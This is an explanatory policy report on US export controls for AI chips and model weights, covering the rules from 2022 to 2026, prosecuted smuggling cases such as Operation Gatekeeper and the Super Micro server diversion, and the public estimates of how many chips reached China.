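# Can Governments Verify Compliance with Controls on AI Chips and Models?

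## What are agencies asked to verify, and under which rules?

Export controls on AI chips let a government decide who abroad may receive the processors that train and run large AI models. The United States has the most extensive set. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's AI chips, and the US government's main aim has been to limit the computing power ("compute") that China can get from them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US rules. BIS said in a press release that its chip controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture those "critical for military advantage".

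Governments have also begun to regulate what people do with the chips. Some laws impose duties for very large training runs, and US rules for a time controlled the export of finished models. The responsible agencies' ability to detect a violation depends a good deal on whether it involves a chip, a training run or a model.

### An object, a process and a file

Diversion is the movement of a legally sold chip to a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid. For instance, servers that a distributor sold to a data centre in Malaysia might end up in Shenzhen. An inspector would be looking for a fairly bulky object. Nvidia's own server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10 kilowatts. Chips and servers carry serial numbers, and an inspector with access to them can check those numbers against the invoice in an afternoon. This confirms where the servers are only at the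 time of the inspection, since the owner can still ship them out the following week.

An unlawful training run is harder to see. Training a large model means running thousands of chips together for weeks or months, and once the run ends the building looks as it did before. While it lasts, an inspector could measure the electricity use and the traffic between machines, and could ask for the operator's logs and customer contracts. From outside, though, a hall of chips training a model looks much like a hall of chips answering users' questions. The inspector also has to know who the customer is, because the same run can be lawful for one company and unlawful for another. (Since November 2026, for example, exporters have needed a licence for chips that will give Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of compute.)

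Unauthorised model transfer means stealing a model, copying it or sending it abroad without the permission the law requires. A model is transferred as a file of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model. A trillion weights take up one or two terabytes at the usual precisions, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can check for missing chips by counting them at the declared site, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an agency would have to catch the copying as it happened or find the copy afterwards. BIS has repealed the only export control written specifically for model weights.

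### From detection to punishment

After an agency detects a violation, it still has to identify who was responsible, gather evidence that will stand up in a legal proceeding, and penalize someone within its reach. An agency can do one of these tasks well and fail at the next.

Suppose officers visit a warehouse in Singapore and find that the chips are gone. They have detected a problem, but they may not be able to tell who took them. The registered buyer may be a shell company set up the month before, and the freight forwarder may know only that a lorry collected the chips. Or the agency may know who took them, but only from an intelligence source that it cannot reveal in court. Or a grand jury may indict a person who lives in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, and the trial may never take place.

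A failed end-use check (an official visit to confirm that an exported item is where, and used as, the exporter declared) is a good reason to open a case, but prosecutors need more evidence to show that someone knowingly broke the law. The case against ALX Solutions, a California company, is an example. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises the complaint, in which prosecutors allege that two defendants used the company to send AI chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The company failed an end-use check in Singapore. Prosecutors also pointed to false classifications on the export papers, customers with no evident means of using such chips, and about $1 million from a Chinese company that was not among the listed end users.

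The number of convictions is therefore a poor measure of how many diversions anyone noticed, and an even worse measure of how many took place.

### Who does what

In the United States, several agencies share this work. BIS decides on licence applications with other departments and has its own agents to investigate violations. Customs officers inspect cargo at the ports and can hold suspicious shipments. The FBI also investigates violations, particularly when it suspects that a foreign state is involved, and the Justice Department prosecutes them.

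Civil and criminal cases often run side by side on the same facts. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS handles the civil cases and can pursue a company that was merely careless, while the Justice Department takes cases with evidence of wilful or knowing misconduct. Cases can start with an end-use check, a detained cargo or a whistleblower, and whistleblowers matter because they can prompt a case without an inspector.

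None of these officers can search a data centre in Malaysia on their own authority. International law does not let one state's investigators exercise police powers on another's territory without consent, so BIS's officers abroad visit companies with the host government's agreement, and sometimes with its officials. In China they depend on the Ministry of Commerce to arrange the visit. A government that dislikes the American controls can delay a visit without refusing it. Since October 2022, BIS has responded to such delays by putting pressure on the company it could not visit. If the host government holds up a check for 60 days, BIS's policy is to place the company on its Unverified List, which makes trade with it more cumbersome, and after a further 60 days to move it towards the Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive US goods. This gives foreign companies a reason to lobby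 their own governments for the visit, but listing a company does not establish where the chips are.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. From then on exporters needed a licence to send the most capable chips to China, and they could expect a refusal. The original test combined a chip's arithmetic speed with the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower links. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the test of link speed and made a chip's total processing performance (TPP) the main measure:

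TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The formula includes the 2 because one multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets usually count that way already, so TPP is usually the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives almost the same result, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the speed at one precision rather than another. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but the rules don't count those. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main control threshold of 4,800.

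TPP makes it fairly easy to identify which chips the rules cover, since a laboratory can measure it, but determining who may have them is harder. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips go to that company's data centre elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters of this in May 2026. An inspector in Kuala Lumpur may therefore find every chip at its documented location and still have to check share registers to learn whether the chips are there lawfully.

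In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to bring every country under one set of export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, covered chips and the weights of some advanced models. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies would have been exempt from licensing, a middle group could have expected approval, and China and others in the lowest tier could have expected refusal.

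Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it. BIS stopped enforcing the rule but left the text in place for another eighteen months, so the written regulations still required licences that the agency had said it would not ask for. Older requirements, including those for Chinese-owned companies abroad, stayed in force. Lawyers complained, with some justification, that nobody could be sure which parts still applied. An agency has trouble verifying compliance with a rule when exporters can plausibly disagree about whether it applies.

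### H200 sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security then loosened the rules in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for some exports to China with case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily, since it has the same processor as the H100 and so the same TPP, though its memory is larger and faster. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, barely qualifies. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000 and does not qualify.

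Applicants have to accept a list of conditions, some much easier to check than others. An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample from every shipment before it leaves. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number that its maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States, which BIS can check against sales records. The Chinese recipient must also screen its own customers and keep barred parties from using the chips over a network. These conditions are harder to check because they concern what happens inside Chinese data centres, which American officers can enter only with permission. BIS has promised to confirm the certifications routinely, by "any methods it deems appropriate".

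The policy is also limited to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants an H200 for a data centre in Malaysia, or wants to buy one from a seller in a third country, still faces a presumption of refusal. To tell a lawful H200 in Shanghai from an unlawful one, an officer would need to know the chip's whole route and see its licence. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence, so there may be few lawful ones to find for now.

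### The five-country licence

The current rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement also covers reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within each of the five countries. It does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files certain reports. The rule also finally deleted most of the AI Diffusion Rule and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), restored earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries.

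The rule's list of countries only partly matches the court record. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand all appear as transit points or false destinations in the smuggling schemes that US prosecutors alleged in 2025, but so does Taiwan, which is not on the list. BIS did not have to defend its selection in advance because it issued the rule without prior notice, and it is taking comments until January 2027. BIS also does not seem to have drafted the rule itself. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

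Requiring exporters to apply before they ship chips probably helps verification mainly by creating paperwork. While BIS was ignoring the Diffusion Rule, an exporter could ship H100s to an ordinary Malaysian buyer without asking anyone, and BIS would have had to find the sale in customs declarations. The application now gives BIS a named buyer and a stated use to compare with what its officers later find. The exemption for American companies somewhat limits this benefit, though their reports should fill part of the gap.

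A licence does not, however, give American officers access to foreign sites. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried to address this by threatening governments directly. It says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. These are severe threats to make against Singapore or Brazil, and it is unclear whether Washington would carry them out over some missing servers.

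### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The rules described so far are regulations, which BIS can change by publishing a new rule, as it did for the H200. Congress may soon write some of them into law. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill by Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. An inspector's task would hardly change, since a Blackwell chip in China is already suspect, but the administration could no longer license such sales.

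Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. This improves the act's chances, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. House and Senate leaders later agreed to include the act in the final package along with two related bills, the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines and the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December 2026. Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), called it "a significant endorsement". As of 4 December, the negotiators had not released the text of the package and neither chamber had voted on it. Until the act becomes law, BIS decides whether Blackwell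 chips may go to China.

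## How have smuggled AI chips been caught?

US prosecutors have described several smuggling routes for AI chips in detail, but they have rarely said how investigators first learned of them. In one large case, agents acted on a tip about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse. In another, the server seller and the chipmaker asked enough questions that the order fell through. Most of the details come from indictments, criminal complaints and plea agreements, and they are allegations unless the defendant has pleaded guilty.

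### The first shipment got through

The best-documented case is Operation Gatekeeper, which federal prosecutors in Houston made public in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The Wire China, a news magazine, reconstructed the individual shipments from court papers.

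In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo, the computer maker, for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight chips, so the order included up to 480. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster, reported that a US attorney later called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources". Anyone checking the company's accounts would have had reason to ask where it got $10.8 million. Visiting the supposed end user, or requesting its data-centre lease, would have tested Hsu's claim about the end user.

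Lenovo said that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court papers indicates that the company took part in the smuggling. BIS had little chance to notice the smuggling at this stage, because a sale between two American addresses generally needs no export licence and creates no export declaration.

The payments also left a trail. Two Chinese companies funded Hao Global through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan, and more than $50 million in wire transfers originated in China over the whole scheme. Banks in the United States must report suspicious transfers to the Treasury, but a bank employee can't tell from a Thai wire transfer what Hsu told Lenovo about the end user.

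On 12 November Hsu travelled to North Carolina to inspect the chips, and then sent shipping papers that falsely described them as "Computer Servers", according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. A courier took them from Lenovo's distribution centre to New York. They left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong. Three checks could have exposed the smuggling, but none happened in time to stop the shipment. A customs officer in New York could have opened a box and compared the contents with the declaration. The courier's records would have revealed the last leg, since the same firm carried the chips all the way. BIS agents could have looked for the chips without asking a foreign government, because the declared end user was supposedly American.

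### A detained shipment, a tip and a ransom

Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a second order, for 300 baseboards costing $55.6 million, and this time named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. BIS agents stopped the first instalment in Atlanta on 24 February. The Wire China describes it as 32 baseboards, but Covering Katy describes it as 32 chips, which would be a much smaller shipment. Neither account explains why the agents chose that shipment.

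Hsu then turned to a group of warehouses around New York City, where, investigators allege, workers covered Nvidia's labels and barcodes with stickers for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, allegedly directed them through a group chat with 20 to 30 members. Investigators traced five shipments to these warehouses. The chips then went to Canada under export papers that described them as "adapters", and from there probably to China. An officer who opened a box and knew what an Nvidia baseboard looks like would have recognized the product despite the stickers, but someone who only read the outside of the box or scanned its barcode would not.

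In early May, agents "received information" about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. The Wire China could not establish who supplied the information. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, said someone had reported it "out of the goodness of their heart". Two days after the tip, an undercover BIS agent went to the warehouse and talked to the workers. Soon afterwards, agents quietly removed all the chips.

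The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken the chips. On 20 May a person connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million for their return if a team could inspect them first. Prosecutors allege that Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, organised the team. On 27 May its members opened boxes in a BIS warehouse and compared the contents with photographs while agents watched on surveillance cameras. The ransom then arrived in a government-controlled account. When three lorries came for the chips the next day, agents detained the goods.

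Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty. The tip also exposed purchases other than Hsu's, because a different seller, in Massachusetts, had sent some of the pallets to New Jersey. Agents might never have found those pallets if they had only followed Hsu after the Atlanta stop.

### The count of 2,107 servers

The largest case by value concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a general manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through its facilities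 in Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, but they have not given a figure for any other period.

Super Micro is not a defendant and said that it had cooperated with investigators, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters. Its chief executive says that the three men deceived the company. The indictment gives this some support, because the company's compliance staff became suspicious. According to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds, and Chang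 allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. He also allegedly helped to produce false leases to make it appear that the buyer had enough data-centre space for the servers, which a phone call to the landlord named on a lease could have exposed.

In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China.

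The US government carried out its own inspection that December. On the 18th, the day before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, sticking them onto some of the same dummies, and packing these in Super Micro boxes. Prosecutors also allege that Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

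An inspector who checks serial numbers against an invoice can therefore find nothing wrong even though the servers are in another country. Switching on a random sample would have shown within minutes whether the servers were real. Electricity bills would help if the buyer said the machines were running, since 2,107 servers with eight H100s each would draw up to about 21 megawatts. But boxed servers draw nothing. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive told senators in December 2026 that computers with its chips often stay boxed for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. A warehouse full of unopened boxes gives little reason for suspicion, so it is a convenient place to hide dummies.

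Prosecutors have not disclosed what first alerted them or whether the Commerce Department's inspectors recognised the dummies. The indictment came three months after the inspection, which is quick for a case of this size, so investigators may well have been watching the group before December.

Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Taiwanese prosecutors have also begun to bring cases. In August 2026, the prosecutors' office in Keelung, a port city, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, had entered China.

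### Front companies in Florida and California

The Florida case involved far fewer chips. Prosecutors in Tampa allege that four people used Janford Realtor, a company that never took part in a property deal, to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) lists four export attempts. Two took 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted the other two, which involved 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s.

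A seller who checks its customers should be suspicious of an estate agency that orders AI chips. Such checks fail when the seller doesn't want to find a problem, and prosecutors allege that the seller in this case was part of the scheme. They say one defendant, Brian Raymond, supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama. Bank records offered a better chance of detecting the smuggling, since they showed over $3.89 million in wire transfers from China to people who supposedly worked in property.

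On 1 October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. The charges cover more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), and an FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold them to the Chinese government. Kovar reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) that the servers were allegedly shipped in 2023 and 2024, well before the arrest, through Malaysia and Singapore with false papers about their users and destinations.

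EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally carry goods rather than buy them, so payments this large for goods should have stood out. In one transaction, Lui paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers, which went to Kuala Lumpur. One of his alleged partners afterwards told an official in Malaysia that a Chinese buyer had received them. Prosecutors have not said when that conversation took place or whether it prompted the case.

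Payments also helped expose ALX Solutions, the Californian company whose failed end-use check in Singapore was described earlier. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of the companies that supposedly received the goods had paid for them, and the money came from Hong Kong and China. An investigator needed both the export declarations and the bank statements to find this mismatch, but customs officers usually have only the declarations and banks only the payments. When agents searched the company's office, they also obtained the defendants' phones, which contained messages about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia.

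### An order that the sellers stopped

In a case from Georgia, the chips never left the seller. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers from a Californian hardware company in October 2023 for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English claimed to act for a company in Thailand and signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China. In January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

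Neither the certificate nor the payment stopped the order. The seller raised concerns when English asked it to copy two associates into emails about the compliance review. It replied that one of them had a company based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through. A second attempt in April 2024, for another 500 servers, also failed.

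Fairly ordinary checks worked well here, although the men's carelessness helped. One of them, Stanley Yi Zheng, had texted another to leave China out of a sales pitch, adding, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence[] against us." The messages are now part of the criminal case. The three men were charged in March 2026, more than two years after the seller raised its doubts. Prosecutors have not disclosed whether the seller or the chipmaker reported the order at the time.

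### What set off each case

The table gives the time from the first known shipment to the charge where the court record allows it.

| Case | Chips and value | Route | First shipment to charge | Legal status | What triggered detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, Southern District of Texas | More than 7,000 H100s and H200s ordered; about $160 million | North Carolina, New York, Singapore, Hong Kong; later New York-area warehouses and Canada | Under 11 months, to Hsu's guilty plea | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty | A tip about a warehouse, then undercover work; reason for the earlier Atlanta stop undisclosed |
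| Janford Realtor, Middle District of Florida | 400 A100s exported; ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped; total value not stated | Malaysia and Thailand | About 13 months | Four people charged in November 2025 | Undisclosed |
| Super Micro servers, Southern District of New York | Servers with B200s, H100s and H200s; $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | United States, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | Between one and just over two years | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large | Undisclosed; the maker's compliance staff had put orders on hold |
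| EarthMade Computer, Central District of California | Servers, chip model not stated; more than $300 million | Los Angeles, Malaysia and Singapore, China | About three years | Lui indicted in September 2026 and arrested in October | Undisclosed |
| ALX Solutions, Central District of California | AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Singapore and Malaysia | Up to 34 months | Two people charged in August 2025 | Undisclosed; evidence includes a failed end-use check and mismatched payments |
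| Thai front companies, Northern District of Georgia | 750 servers, 600 of them controlled; about $170 million | Planned through Thailand | No shipment; 29 months from order to charge | Three people charged in March 2026 | Checks by the seller and the chipmaker stopped the order; what began the criminal case is undisclosed |

Prosecutors have good reasons to withhold the information missing from the last column. An informant may still be useful, and a bank's report to the Treasury is confidential by law. But the gaps make it hard to judge which kind of check deserves more money. Of the six cases, only Gatekeeper is publicly known to have involved a tip, and agents had already stopped one shipment in that case for other reasons. Customs inspections may have started some of the other cases, or none of them.

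Private companies made most of the checks that appear in the record. Super Micro's staff put shipments on hold as the orders grew, and the Californian seller in the Georgia case noticed that someone copied into an email had a company in China. Lenovo asked who the end user was and accepted a false answer. These companies see the customer months before any official does, but they also earn money from the sale. Grunewald asked whether a company like Lenovo should have done "better due diligence". The buyer had no assets but wanted $160 million worth of goods, which suggests that Lenovo should have.

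### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and US officials have been investigating whether some of them went to China. According to the government's account, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024 after identifying possible diversion, and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June 2025, BIS agents did an on-site check in Singapore with local law enforcement. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still under way in December 2026.

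The public account omits what the agents found in Singapore a year and a half ago. They may have found every chip in place, or they may have found that some were missing, which prosecutors are still trying to explain.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to inspect shipments. He said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, in June 2025 according to the government's account. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, but was still investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had done so.

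Nvidia's statement that it has no proof of smuggling can be true, but it would carry more weight if the company had inspected all of the boxes instead of only some. Blocked inspections don't prove smuggling either, since a data-centre operator may have customers and trade secrets to protect. They were a sound commercial reason to stop selling, but a prosecutor would need shipping records, payments or a witness. Congressional Democrats have asked whether officials halted the inquiry, and YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reports limits on investigators' contact with Nvidia.

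Huang conceded at the same hearing that smugglers have taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He placed the problem "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". This fits the court cases fairly well. In Gatekeeper, the chips went from Nvidia to Lenovo, then to a shell company in Houston, and then to a buyer neither manufacturer had knowingly dealt with.

### Blind spots, and the chips nobody caught

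The cases are good evidence of smugglers' methods, and the same few recur: a front company as buyer, a false end user in a country where sales are easier, a freight firm in Southeast Asia, and money from someone not named on the export papers. Investigators, banks and server makers can all look for these.

The cases also show where the controls gave officials little to check, such as on the first leg to Southeast Asia. EconoTimes reports that in a Los Angeles case the papers for Malaysia and Singapore appeared valid when the goods left, and that prosecutors said those destinations did not require licences at the time. The violation began only with the onward shipment to China, outside the reach of American customs officers. The licence requirement of November 2026 should help here.

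Sales inside the United States are harder to track. Hsu used an American company to buy from an American distribution centre, so the new licence requirement would not have applied. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. Some of these deals may be lawful, but BIS would have to learn about them from the companies, a later export declaration or a source, because it has nothing to inspect at the original sale.

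Court records are much weaker evidence of how often smuggling succeeds. The indictments could look the same whether agents caught half of all smugglers or one in fifty. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, asked of the Houston scheme, "how many more like them are there?" Nobody can tell from the records, partly because the defendants are not a random sample of smugglers. Most of them lived in the United States or travelled there, and many left messages on phones that agents could seize. A broker in Shenzhen who buys from a dealer in Kuala Lumpur and never uses an American bank or airport is much less likely to appear in an American court.

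The number of cases also depends on how hard the government looks for smuggling. Peters (2026), the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House subcommittee in February that violators "exploit our limited numbers" by increasing diversion. If indictments rise next year, the cause could be more smuggling or just more enforcement agents.

The record is also out of date by the time it becomes public. Lui's alleged shipments ended in 2024 but became public only in October 2026. If other cases take as long, those about diversions in 2026 will reach court in 2028 or 2029. The cases known today would also be mostly evidence about the chips and routes of two years ago.

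Even the dollar figures in the indictments measure different things. Gatekeeper's $160 million includes chips that agents seized before export. The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case is the value of everything the front company bought, and prosecutors have said only that at least $510 million of it went to China during a few weeks in spring 2025. Adding the headline figures together therefore gives neither the amount smuggled nor the amount caught.

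## How many chips are diverted, and how good are the estimates?

The best public estimates are that several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, though the researchers who made them think the true figure could easily be half or twice that. Nobody can count the chips directly, so researchers count sellers in China, scale up from known cases, compare trade records, or identify imported chips that nobody can locate. Each method requires a guess about how much smuggling left no trace.

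### Counting the sellers

In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a first guess that smugglers would bring in hundreds of chips that year, or plausibly the low thousands (CNAS 2023). Two years later, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, the same researchers estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024 (Grunewald and Fist 2025). They put a 90 percent chance on the true number being between roughly 20,000 and 800,000.

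They modelled two routes. On the first, many small vendors in China sell chips that shell companies bought abroad. Reporters had found about 70 vendors advertising banned Nvidia chips online and had verified 25 of them, so Grunewald and Fist allowed for 38 to 150. They assumed that the average vendor sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. If we take the middle of each range in proportional terms, the sum is:

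75 vendors × 130 chips a month × 12 months = 117,000 chips

The estimate is about 7,800 chips if both inputs are at the bottom of their ranges and 1.8 million if both are at the top.

On the second route, smugglers set up real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia, buy chips in bulk and send some to China. The model includes one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. Grunewald and Fist put the chance of both routes operating at once at only 20 percent, so the vendors largely determine the central estimate.

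The weakest assumption is the number of chips per vendor. The researchers collected press reports that imply an average of about 200 a year, the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell only 15,000 chips. The researchers assumed a higher average because single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips had come to light, and because the largest smugglers have the most reason to avoid reporters. That argument is fair, but it means most of the estimated 140,000 chips come from sales that nobody observed. The researchers also concede that their approach looks for ways smuggling could succeed and so probably understates the difficulties.

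Resellers' stock offers a partial check. The researchers found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual chips on three Chinese sites. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per single-chip listing. Applying those averages to all the listings gives nearly 100,000 chips on sale in December 2024. But few sellers gave a figure, some listings were probably fake, and two sellers can advertise the same chips. The total could also miss sales to large buyers, who wouldn't need a public listing.

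Estimating the number of smuggled chips from their prices is even harder. A high premium in China would suggest that the chips are scarce. A low one could mean that they are plentiful or that demand is weak, as it may have been for a while after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, to resume in July 2025. Estimates of the premium also differ. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States, with delivery in weeks. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, puts resale prices at up to twice what server makers charge. The two may be using different American prices for comparison.

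### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, measured by speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A B200 counts for more than two and an A100 for about a third.

The estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. The Super Micro servers (141,000) and the chips that Nvidia did not find at Megaspeed's sites (111,000) make up nearly nine-tenths of this total. Nobody has been charged in the Megaspeed case.

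Epoch's researchers then discount the allegations, assuming that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the Megaspeed chips. Taking the midpoints leaves about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and cutting a further fifth for inaccurate reporting leaves about 150,000. Finally, they divide by the share of smuggling that came to light. Their central assumption of 25 percent gives a total of about 600,000, while 10 percent gives 1.5 million and 80 percent gives only 190,000. (A footnote gives the upper limit as 60 percent.) These figures are close to the full model's result of 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the assumed share of smuggling that came to light.

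The evidence for that number comes from other crimes. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud, and argues that catching a repeat smuggler also exposes the earlier shipments. Chip smuggling may resemble fraud in this respect, but tax authorities can audit people at random to find out how much evasion they usually miss, and nobody has done similar random checks for chips.

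A second calculation uses vendors in China, much as Grunewald and Fist's did, and gives 700,000. Epoch's researchers average the two, which produces a narrower range than either calculation alone but adds no evidence. A cautious reader could keep the wider limits of 180,000 and 2.3 million.

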